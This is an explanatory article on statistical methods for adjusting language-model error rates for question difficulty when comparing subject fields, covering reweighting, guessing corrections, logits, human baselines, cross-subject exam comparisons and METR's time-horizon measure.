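# Adjusting for question difficulty when comparing language model errors across fields

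## Why raw error rates mislead when fields are compared

Difficulty adjustment compares a language model's error rates in two subjects as if the test questions in both were equally hard. Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers, and often report the results by subject. Error rates usually differ between subjects. When a model gets more questions wrong in law than in biology, it may be weaker in law, or the law questions may be harder. Error rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

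People who study human oversight of AI have a particular reason to ask whether question difficulty explains why models err more in some fields. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Raters judge some subjects better than others. If models also err more in the subjects raters judge poorly, poor feedback might be part of the cause, but only a gap that question difficulty does not explain could support that reading. The same concern lies behind GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the benchmark tracker labindex, it was intended for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do.

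*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the questions matter. It tested nine models on two sets of science problems. On olympiad-style problems, the models did best in chemistry, then physics, then biology. On research tasks, they again did best in chemistry, but did better in biology than in physics. The models were the same both times, so the change in order must come from the questions or the kind of work they demand. The problem writers also discarded or changed many problems that OpenAI's internal models could solve, so the error rate in each subject depends partly on how hard the writers tried to make problems those models would fail.

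Here, an item is one test question together with its answer key. The definition includes the key because an "error" is a mismatch between answer and key, and keys can be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited cases in which models had lost marks on six physics benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of them. A field is a subject area, such as medicine or mathematics, whose items are compared with those of another. The raw gap is the difference between a model's error rates in two fields before any adjustment. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains when items of equal difficulty are compared, on a stated scale.

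Some comparisons avoid the problem of unequal difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models across languages by giving them the same items in translation, so difficulty cancels out if translation leaves it unchanged. Comparing two models within one field is also safe because both answer the same items. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, could report that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law while Grok 4 led in health. But a law question has no counterpart in health the way an English question can have one in Urdu, so researchers need a difficulty scale that covers both fields to compare a single model's performance in them.

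### Difficulty for whom

An item's difficulty depends on who is answering it. The simplest measure is facility, the share of a stated group of people who answer the item correctly. That group is the reference group, which can also consist of models when their answers define an item's difficulty. On the full GPQA set, labindex lists an average accuracy of 65% for experts with doctorates in the relevant science, and 34% for skilled people from outside that science who could search the web freely.

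Researchers often convert such shares into logits. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, 50% correct is 0, the experts' 65% is about +0.62 and the outsiders' 34% is about −0.66. The same GPQA questions are therefore about 1.3 logits harder for the outsiders than for the experts. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that human baselines in AI testing often come from narrow convenience samples, so the measured difficulty of a problem depends partly on who was sampled. They use language models to estimate what share of the world's population would solve each item.

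Researchers build difficulty scales from people's answers, models' answers, or features of the items themselves. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) uses a very crude scale of people's answers, counting a question as easy if more than 60% of the test's norm population got it right. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) uses a finer one, ranking an examination's items by the share of examinees who answered correctly, from percentile 0 for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. These ranks are relative to the other items in the same examination, so the 70th percentile of a medical exam and the 70th percentile of a law exam may be quite different levels of difficulty.

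Models' answers are cheaper to collect. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives the share of 4,272 models that solved each item in MMLU, a benchmark with 56 subjects in the paper's dataset. The distribution of these shares varies widely between subjects. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together.

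A scale of this kind is circular when used to compare fields, though, because if all models are weak in a field, its items will be rated as hard. *UrduMMLU* (2026) reports that nearly all the capable models tested did best in Islamic studies, followed by Urdu grammar, Urdu language and Urdu literature, and interprets this consistency as a sign of real differences in subject difficulty. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if all the models had seen too little Urdu literature in training.

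One way around this problem is to use features of the items themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 0 to 5 and above on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. These ratings depend on the rubric and the model that applies it, but not on who has answered the item.

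### Reweighting: a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 items in each of two fields, with every item rated easy or hard on the same scale. Field A has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, while field B has 30 easy and 70 hard. In both fields the model gets 10% of the easy items and 40% of the hard items wrong. It makes 8 + 8 = 16 errors in A and 3 + 28 = 31 in B. The raw error rate is 15 percentage points higher in B only because B has more hard items.

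If the model is weaker in B, with errors on 15% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, its raw error rate there becomes 4.5 + 35 = 39.5%, and the raw gap grows to 23.5 points. A fair comparison gives both fields the same mix, such as half easy and half hard. Field A then has an error rate of (10 + 40) / 2 = 25%, and field B has (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5%. The gap shrinks to 7.5 points, so the other 16 came from the difference in mix.

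Epidemiologists do the same when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one by applying both countries' age-specific rates to one standard population. In symbols, if e_A(d) and e_B(d) are the error rates at difficulty d, and the weights w(d) are the same for both fields and sum to one, then

adjusted gap = Σ w(d) × [e_B(d) − e_A(d)]

The adjusted gap depends on the choice of weights. In the example, it is 6 points with A's mix of 80 and 20, and 8.5 with B's mix. The raw gap can even have the opposite sign from the gap at each level of difficulty, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If the model's error rates in B were 8% and 35%, it would do better in B than in A at both levels of difficulty but still have a higher raw error rate in B, 26.9% against 16%.

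Reweighting can leave some difference in difficulty because "hard" is a wide category. If B's hard items are harder than A's, some of the remaining 7.5 points still comes from difficulty. The method also needs overlap, a range of difficulty in which both fields have items. If B had no easy items, any estimate of the model's error rate on easy items in B would be extrapolation.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe any benchmark score as the model's success rate at each difficulty, averaged over the benchmark's own mix of difficulties. They estimated that mix for 25 benchmarks from models' answers. In ten of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. Because the difficulty scale was set separately for each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, these figures measure how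 unevenly spread a benchmark's difficulties are, but they can't show whether a medical benchmark is harder than a mathematical one.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the same point with a thought experiment based on real data. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right on roughly 3,800 items whose main demand was knowledge of the natural sciences. Repeating the hardest of these items 500 times would lower the score to below 40%, but the model's ability, defined as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, would stay at 4.3.

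Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, offer a real case of a raw gap that mostly dissolves. They gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions from entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 13.2 points less accurate in electrical engineering. But 60.8% of the electrical items required the model to read a figure, such as a circuit diagram, against 23.5% of the computer items, and figures gave every model trouble. The published totals allow a breakdown by type of item:

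| Accuracy (%) | Computer engineering | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all items | 76.9 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text only | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with figure | 54.3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5, all items | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5, text only | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5, with figure | 65.5 | 77.0 |

With equal weight on text and figure items, Claude's gap falls from 13.2 points to about 2.5. GPT-5's raw lead of 1.8 points in electrical engineering instead grows to about 7.6, though much of that could be noise because computer engineering has only 58 figure items. Across all four models, the odds of a correct answer in electrical engineering were 0.70 times those in computer engineering before adjustment and 1.10 times afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.56), so a moderate gap in either direction is still possible.

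It is less clear that this adjusts for difficulty in the human sense. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad had no scores from human candidates, so the figures may be hard only for models. Whether to adjust for the figures at all depends on the purpose of the comparison. A student who needs help with circuits needs a model that can read circuit diagrams, so for that student most of the 13 points reflect a real difference in performance.

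### Guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option items right. If it really solves a share k of the items and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k) / m. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If a model can solve 60% of the items in each of two fields and guesses at random on the rest, it will score 70% in a field that uses four-option questions and 60% in one that asks for free answers. This 10-point gap comes entirely from the question format. Zhou and colleagues record how hard an item is to guess as its "unguessability", which is 75% for a four-option question and 100% for a good open one.

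Answer formats differ between fields. In *FrontierScience*, olympiad answers in physics and chemistry are single numbers or algebraic expressions, while biology answers are short phrases, which are probably easier to get right by luck. Scores in *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, range from 32.2% to 65.2% across functional domains, but answer formats vary between parts of the benchmark, so the paper also compares matched problems. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, do not attribute the difference between an English benchmark and its Indian-language counterpart to language, since the two can also differ in option structure, difficulty and subject mix.

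The correction matters even when both fields use the same format, because guessing narrows the gap between their scores. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports mean accuracy of 0.81 in labour law and 0.71 in procedural law, where random choice would score 0.25. The correction lowers these to 0.75 and 0.61, which widens the gap from 10 points to about 13. It lowers low scores more than high ones. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes its base model's 51.94% as closer to chance plus partial knowledge than the scores models get on medical or legal exams. If every item had four options, that score would correspond to about 36% of items solved without guessing. On GPQA, the correction lowers the outsiders' score from 34% to 12% and the experts' from 65% to 53%.

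The corrected figures are approximations because they assume blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, and a tempting wrong option can pull a model's accuracy below chance.

### Percentage points and logits

A gap of five percentage points in accuracy reflects a larger difference in performance near the top of the scale than in the middle. If a model scores 52.5% in one field and 47.5% in another, the gap is 0.20 logits. If it scores 97.5% and 92.5%, the gap is 1.15 logits, nearly six times as much. In the first case, the model makes about a tenth more errors in its weaker field, and in the second it makes three times as many.

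Measuring gaps in logits instead of percentage points can change how they compare. On the multiple-choice questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 81.9% in biology and 76.9% in medicine, and the older GPT-4o scored 57.0% and 52.2%. Their gaps between the two fields are almost equal in percentage points, at 5.0 and 4.8, but in logits GPT-5.4's gap is 0.31 and GPT-4o's is 0.19. In the worked example, the model's error rate was higher in field B than in field A by 5 points on easy items and 10 points on hard ones. In logits those differences are 0.46 and 0.41, so the model is about equally far behind in field B at both levels of difficulty.

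Logits are useful for comparing ability because, in the simplest version of item response theory, a given increase in ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same number of logits on every item. Someone who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect will find percentage points more useful. Reports of an adjusted gap should state its unit, difficulty scale and weights.

Neither unit helps much when a model's score is close to 100%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, which leaves about seven errors across biology, physics and chemistry. According to labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of those questions, or about sixteen, may be invalid. That is more than twice the number the model gets wrong, and a few wrong answer keys in one science could create a gap between fields or hide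 one.

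## Human accuracy as a difficulty scale

If people have answered the same items as a model, their accuracy is an obvious measure of difficulty. Researchers can compare the model's error rates in two fields on items that the same share of people answered correctly. Sorting items into easy and hard, as in the worked example above, leaves differences in difficulty within each category. A regression avoids this by using each item's facility, which is the share of people who answered it correctly.

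### From people's answers to an adjusted gap

The researcher first has a stated reference group answer every item and computes each item's facility, p. For items with m options, the guessing correction turns p into k, the estimated share of people who can solve the item without guessing. A four-option item with a facility of 55% has a k of 40%. The item's difficulty, d, is the logit of k with its sign reversed, so that harder items get higher values:

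d = −ln(k / (1 − k))

An item that half the group can solve has a difficulty of 0, and one that 12% can solve has a difficulty of about 2.

Some items have no logit, because everyone solved them, nobody did, or people did worse than chance. Researchers can set k to 2% or 98% for such items, but this treats all the hardest items as equally hard. If they drop the items instead, and most of them belong to one field, the comparison loses the hardest items mainly from that field.

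The last step is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome that either happens or doesn't, in this case an error by the model. Let F be 0 for items in field A and 1 for items in field B:

logit(P(error)) = α + β·d + γ·F + δ·d·F

Here α is the model's log-odds of an error in field A at difficulty 0, and β is the increase in those log-odds for each logit of difficulty. The field term, γ, is the adjusted gap at difficulty 0. The interaction, δ, lets the slope differ by field, so the log-odds of an error in field B rise by β + δ per logit of difficulty. At difficulty d, the adjusted gap is γ + δ·d logits.

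Suppose the regression gives α = −2, β = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3. The predicted error rates are then:

| Share of people who can solve the item | Difficulty | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −2 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 12% | 2 | 40.1% | 66.8% |

The model is about equally good in both fields on easy items and much worse in B on hard ones. A researcher who reported only γ would miss this. Anyone who needs a single figure can average the predicted error rates over the same mix of difficulties in both fields. With equal weight on the three levels in the table, the gap is 10.9 percentage points.

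The logistic curve gives a predicted error rate at every difficulty, even where one field has no items, so researchers still have to check that the fields' difficulty ranges overlap. They also have to allow for the model's own guessing. Random guessing on four-option items is wrong 75% of the time, so the predicted error rate should level off at 75% rather than 100%. Multiplying the curve by 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of options, sets this limit.

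### Expert and novice accuracy

Expert accuracy reflects how hard an item is for someone with the relevant training. Novice accuracy also reflects how much of that training the item requires. The two can rank items in opposite orders, as with these invented medical questions, which ask for free answers:

| Question | Doctors correct | Lay people correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which vitamin deficiency causes Wernicke's encephalopathy? | 95% | 5% |
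| A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? | 50% | 25% |

Doctors find the vitamin question easier than the probability question, but lay people find it harder. The gap between the two groups is 5.9 logits on the vitamin question, which is nearly impossible without medical training but routine with it. The gap is only 1.1 logits on the probability question, whose answer is about 2%, because medical training helps less with that kind of reasoning.

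The choice of scale can therefore reverse an adjusted gap between fields. Suppose a model gets 20% of the items wrong in each of two fields, one that mostly tests facts every specialist knows and one that mostly tests reasoning that specialists also find hard. The model looks weaker in the factual field on the expert scale, because experts find those items easy, but stronger there on the novice scale, because novices find them hard. Someone who wants to know where the model falls short of a professional needs the expert scale.

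"Novice" can mean quite different people in different studies. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave 203 five-option questions to two certified gastroenterologists and two "novices". The experts averaged 62.8% and the novices 38.9%, a gap of about 1.3 logits after the guessing correction. The corresponding gap between experts and outsiders on GPQA is about 2.1 logits. But the gastroenterology novices were doctors already training in the specialty, while GPQA's outsiders came from other fields and could search the web, so the larger gap on GPQA does not establish that its questions require more training.

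Few datasets appear to include both expert and novice accuracy for more than one field. The best-known is GPQA, which covers three fields, all natural sciences.

### Different people in different fields

The main weakness of human accuracy as a scale is that each field usually has its own examinees. If 60% of doctors answer a medical item correctly and 60% of law graduates answer a legal one correctly, the two items have the same difficulty on this scale. But if the law graduates are better at law than the doctors are at medicine, the legal item is harder.

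A short calculation shows how this distorts the regression. Suppose the log-odds that a group solves an item equal the group's ability, θ, minus the item's true difficulty, b. The difficulty that researchers measure from facility is then b − θ, which is too low for the field with the abler examinees. If the slope β is the same in both fields, the regression's field term comes out as

γ + β × (θ_B − θ_A)

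If β = 0.8 and the examinees in field B are one logit abler than those in field A, the regression gives a gap of 0.8 logits even when the true gap is zero. A model that gets 12% of items wrong in A would then appear to get 23% wrong in B on items of equal facility. Collecting more answers from the same two groups reduces the uncertainty in this estimate but doesn't remove the bias. It is also unclear what it would mean for a lawyer to be as able in law as a doctor is in medicine, since they have learned different things.

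Benchmark designers have good reason to match experts to fields, because they usually want to know whether a trained person can answer the questions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, matched the experts in its human baseline to fields and subfields. *KNIGHT* (2026), which presents a method for generating multiple-choice questions, recruited ten experts for each of three topics, who answered questions only on their own topic. Both designs give a human score for each field, but these scores don't put the fields on a common scale.

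Even within one science, experts differ in what they know. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% within his own specialty. The share of chemists who answer a question correctly therefore depends partly on how many of them work on its topic.

The chemists' answers also do little to separate hard questions from easy ones. Two or three of the eight chemists were wrong on 414 of the 600 questions (69%). If all the questions were equally hard and every chemist had the same 73.3% chance of answering each correctly, that would happen on about 54% of them. The number of wrong answers per question thus varies less than chance alone would produce, perhaps because each chemist's specialty makes up for gaps in the others' knowledge. The answers are still good evidence that the questions are answerable, since at least five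 chemists chose the keyed answer on 94% of them.

### The same people in several fields

The remedy is to have the same people answer items in every field. Exam researchers have long used this method to study whether some school subjects are harder than others. Coe (2007), in *Common examinee methods*, gives the example of 583,300 candidates who took both English and mathematics in England's GCSE exams at about age 16. On average, they did 0.3 of a grade better in English. Because the same candidates took both exams, the result cannot be explained by differences in sex, social background, school or earlier attainment between two sets of candidates.

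The difference may also have arisen because the candidates had better English teachers, or worked harder at English because they enjoyed it more. It also varies with the group of candidates. Mathematics was 0.6 of a grade harder than English among girls, but only 0.04 of a grade harder among boys. Coe notes that this is hard to reconcile with the view that difficulty is a property of the exam alone.

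When people choose their subjects, those who take both of the subjects being compared may be few and unusual. About 43,000 candidates took physics and 35,000 took media studies, but fewer than 1,300 took both. A simulation by Bramley (2016), in *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty*, shows how far choice can distort the comparison. Bramley gave 10,000 imaginary students scores in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art, with the same distribution of grades in each subject so that all four were equally hard. Scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry correlated strongly with each other and less strongly with art. Each student then took only their two best subjects.

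Students who took art scored 0.8 to 0.9 of a grade higher in it than in their other subject. Kelly's method, a standard technique that adjusts each subject's grades until students do equally well in it and in their other subjects, rated art as 0.86 of a grade easier than chemistry. The difference arose only because people good at art had chosen it. Fields could likewise appear to differ in difficulty if paid annotators chose which fields' questions to answer.

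Benton (2024), in *I reviewed all 866 of Ofqual's subject pairs visualisations*, applied Kelly's method to real GCSE results and found Russian 2.8 grades easier than mathematics. Many students who take Russian probably learned it outside school, so the figure probably reflects their background more than the exam's difficulty. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, still makes comparisons of this kind. Its *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024* compares students with similar earlier results and fits a statistical model to candidates' grades across subjects, but it lists teaching time, motivation and uptake by different groups among the factors that could explain differences.

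When a test is compulsory, students can't opt out of their weak subjects, so their choices don't skew comparisons between subjects. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from Japan's compulsory national test for ninth-graders, with answers from 928,509 students. On average the students got 49.7% right in science, 52.0% in mathematics and 69.3% in Japanese, which makes the Japanese items about 0.8 logits easier than the science items for that year group. These differences still reflect what Japanese schools teach and how well they teach it.

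The human accuracy estimates in this dataset are very precise, but the model estimates are not, because the test has only 21 items in science, 14 in mathematics and 9 in Japanese. Among the multiple-choice items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 64% of the 11 in science, all 4 in mathematics and all 5 in Japanese. Even with 100 items in each field and an error rate of about 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two fields would be about ±0.7 logits.

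Brazil's national school-leaving exam, ENEM, has more items. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) tested models on 184 of its questions, 44 to 50 in each of four areas, and notes that Brazilian students do worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in languages and humanities. It also doubts that difficulty for people is the main influence on the models' scores. Another study of ENEM, *Multidimensional Bayesian IRT Model for Hierarchical Latent Structures* (2020), analysed 44,000 students who had completed every part of the exam. It estimated a separate ability for each student in each subject, and these abilities were correlated. One natural sciences item depended heavily on mathematical ability. So even the same person's ability differs between fields, and some items draw on more than one field.

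In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress publishes how students answered some of its past questions. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used 549 of these questions: 252 in reading, 204 in history and 93 in economics. However, the shares of students who answered correctly are not comparable across grades, because only fourth-graders answered the fourth-grade questions.

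School exams in different subjects can be compared through the pupils who take both, but almost no professionals have trained in both medicine and law. Researchers could ask doctors and lawyers to answer both sets of items, but each group would be novices in the other's field. Suppose each group answers 60% of the items in its own field correctly, while doctors get 40% right in law and lawyers get 20% right in medicine. If the two groups are equally good outside their own training, the legal items are about one logit easier for novices. This doesn't establish whether medical items are harder for doctors than legal items are for lawyers. The design also doubles the number of answers researchers must collect, and accuracy on many of the items would be near chance.

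### ReliabilityBench

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to put several kinds of question on one human difficulty scale. Their benchmark, ReliabilityBench, covers five tasks: addition, anagrams, questions about the locations and sizes of cities, science questions, and practical text transformations such as reformatting data. For four of the tasks, they found a feature of the questions that tracked how hard people expected them to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. For science, they combined existing human ratings of difficulty.

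They then fitted a logistic curve for each task to convert its measure to a common scale from 0 to 100, which represents the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35 on this scale, a seven-letter anagram scores 50, and one advanced chemistry question scores 99.97. Because the scale reflects people's expectations, the researchers separately tested how well it matched performance. According to Romero and colleagues, the dataset also includes success rates on 401 items from 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78.

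Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts so that one population would set the difficulty of all five tasks. This reduces the problem of different examinees, but it crowds many specialist questions near the top of the scale because the general public cannot solve them. Two questions that hardly any lay person can answer may differ greatly in difficulty for chemists. Romero and colleagues also point out that the dataset has no information on individual participants, so nobody can calculate separate scales for people with and without a scientific education.

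The study tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, none released after 2023, so its error rates are out of date. GPT-4 was almost always right on science questions up to medium difficulty but still failed on some anagrams that people considered easy. Its error rates therefore differed between types of question that people expected to be equally difficult.

### How many people must answer each item

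Facility is an estimate, and with few answers it is a poor one. If n people answer an item independently, the standard error of its facility is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the standard error of its logit is roughly 1 / √(n·p(1 − p)). The guessing correction increases the uncertainty further. For an item with a true facility of 60%, the figures are:

| Answers per item | Standard error of facility | In logits | In logits, corrected for guessing among four options |
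|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 3 points | 0.12 | 0.15 |

With only three human answers per item, the logit figures are only a rough guide. The measured facility can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and an item that 60% of people can answer has a 28% chance of scoring 0 or 100%, where the logit is infinite. If two out of three people are right, the exact 95% confidence interval for the item's facility is 9% to 99%. Thirty answers are enough to tell easy items from hard ones, and a few hundred are enough for fine distinctions. Noisy difficulty scores also tend to make the regression adjust too little for difficulty.

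Some benchmarks are at the low end of this range. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, has answers from two or three students per problem. Its human accuracy, 57.3% in optics and 42.3% in electromagnetism, is averaged over many problems, so it gives some indication of how hard each area is, but two or three answers give very little information about a single problem. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) collected six answers to each of 1,737 test questions from a pool of 300 medical students. At a facility of 60%, six answers give a standard error of 20 points. But the study assigned questions to students at random, which keeps one strong group of students from making a whole batch of questions look easy.

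These standard errors assume that each answer to an item comes from a new, randomly chosen person. Often the same few people answer every item, so a strong or weak panel shifts the whole field's measured difficulty. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), practitioners scored from 25.0% to 67.5% on 40 industrial maintenance questions. Using the strongest practitioner as the reference instead of the weakest would change the set's measured difficulty by 1.8 logits.

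The gastroenterology study has the same problem. Its four physicians gave 812 answers, and if these had been independent, their average accuracy of 50.9% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Simsek and colleagues report a much wider 95% confidence interval, from 27% to 74%, because there were only four physicians and their accuracy differed so much. Adding more questions would hardly narrow it. The interval is about 2.0 logits wide, twice the uncorrected distance between the experts and the trainees.

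The individual scores are also hard to interpret. Both experts had passed the real board exam, but the reported figures imply that one of them scored about 57% on these practice questions, below the real exam's pass mark of 61.5%. That physician may have forgotten material since the exam, or the practice questions may have been harder. With only two experts, the share who answered a given question correctly can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Simsek and colleagues call their human results preliminary and warn against treating them as representative of gastroenterologists. These results would be a weak basis for comparing a model's errors in gastroenterology with its errors in another specialty.

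### The quality of published baselines

Small human panels are common. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found problems throughout the human baselines used in AI testing: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review of 31 studies, found that 12 had no comparison with experts and 35% had inadequate sample sizes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, also assesses whether the human comparison is adequate.

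New reporting standards address some of these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report the number of human participants, how they were recruited, what biases this probably introduced, and how the human test differed from the model's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for researchers to report which humans served as the reference, under what conditions, and how the comparison with the model was made fair.

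A human baseline can meet all these requirements and still be useless for comparing fields. Testing fifty cardiologists on cardiology and fifty tax lawyers on tax law, with both groups well documented, gives a good human score for each field but doesn't show which field's questions are harder. Comparing difficulty requires some people to answer questions in both fields, and the published data have to include each person's answer to each question.

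## Working time and rated demands as difficulty scales

Few people can answer questions in both medicine and law, so researchers have looked for difficulty scales that don't need them. One scale uses working time, so a task that takes a doctor an hour counts as equally hard as one that takes a lawyer an hour. Another uses ratings of what each item demands, based only on its text. Either kind of scale can cover any number of fields, but only if an hour, or a rating of 4, means the same in all of them.

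### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known scale of working time in 2025. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human professional, and the model's own speed doesn't count. METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks. In a follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it estimated them in other fields from published benchmark scores, using a logistic curve:

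P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's human working time, h is the model's horizon, and c is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 0.25 for a four-option question. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts logits to a probability. The slope β is the number of logits a model loses each time t doubles.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's log-odds of success are 1.2 and it succeeds 77% of the time. On a four-hour task it succeeds 23% of the time. If the tasks were four-option questions, guessing would raise these figures to 83% and 42%, and the score at the horizon from 50% to 62.5%.

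Horizons lead directly to an adjusted gap. If a model has the same slope in fields A and B, then on tasks of equal length, leaving guessing aside,

adjusted gap = β × log₂(h_A / h_B) logits

At a slope of 0.6, a horizon 50 times shorter in B than in A gives a gap of 3.4 logits. For example, with horizons of 100 minutes in A and 2 minutes in B, the model would complete 88% of ten-minute tasks in A and 20% in B.

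METR's 2025 estimates for the best models of the time fell into two main groups. In science questions, contest mathematics and software, horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Many of the estimates were extrapolations outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

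METR could fit the slope only where it had scores for individual tasks or for difficulty groups such as easy, medium and hard. Where it had only an overall score, as for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the rough average on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score. The assumed slope strongly affects the horizon when a score is far from 50%. If a model completes 20% of a set of two-minute tasks, a slope of 0.3 gives a horizon of 5 seconds, a slope of 0.6 gives 24 seconds, and a slope of 1.2 gives 54 seconds.

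### Whose minutes

METR's working times also came from very different sources:

| Benchmark | Source of the working times |
|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Mean of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | One METR researcher's own times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | An estimate of how candidates should divide a 180-minute exam among 15 questions |
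| LiveCodeBench (programming) | A rule of thumb of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Length of recorded demonstrations |

METR also treated failed attempts differently across benchmarks. For OSWorld and the mathematics benchmarks, it divided the working time by the share of people who succeed. This gives the expected total time if people try the task one after another until someone solves it, so a ten-minute problem that half of them can solve counts as 20 minutes. METR didn't make this correction for its software tasks, because many people failed those for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the relevant expertise. It notes that this may make software horizons look too short compared with the others.

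Differences between the people tested in each field distort working time as a measure of difficulty, just as they distort human accuracy. If the people timed in field B are more skilled and work twice as fast as those in field A would on equally hard tasks, B's tasks look half as long, and so does the model's horizon there. At a slope of 0.6, this creates a gap of 0.6 logits, enough to lower a success rate from 50% to 35%. That error is small compared with the gap between computer use and the other fields, which is more than 3 logits at the assumed slope. But horizons of 50 and 200 minutes are only 1.2 logits apart, so the 2025 estimates are too rough to show whether models were better at, for example, contest mathematics than at science.

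METR described the limits of the method in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Different conventions for timing people could shift horizons by a further factor of 1.25 or more. METR still holds that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Its extreme example is Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

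The 2025 comparison probably cannot be extended to current models with the same tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page tracking new models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR still refers readers to the earlier follow-up for other fields.

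### When longer tasks are not harder

Adjusting for working time only makes sense if models fail more often on longer tasks. METR regards this relationship as too weak if its slope is below 0.25, because the odds of failure then rise by less than 28% when a task's length doubles. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models have slopes below 0.25.

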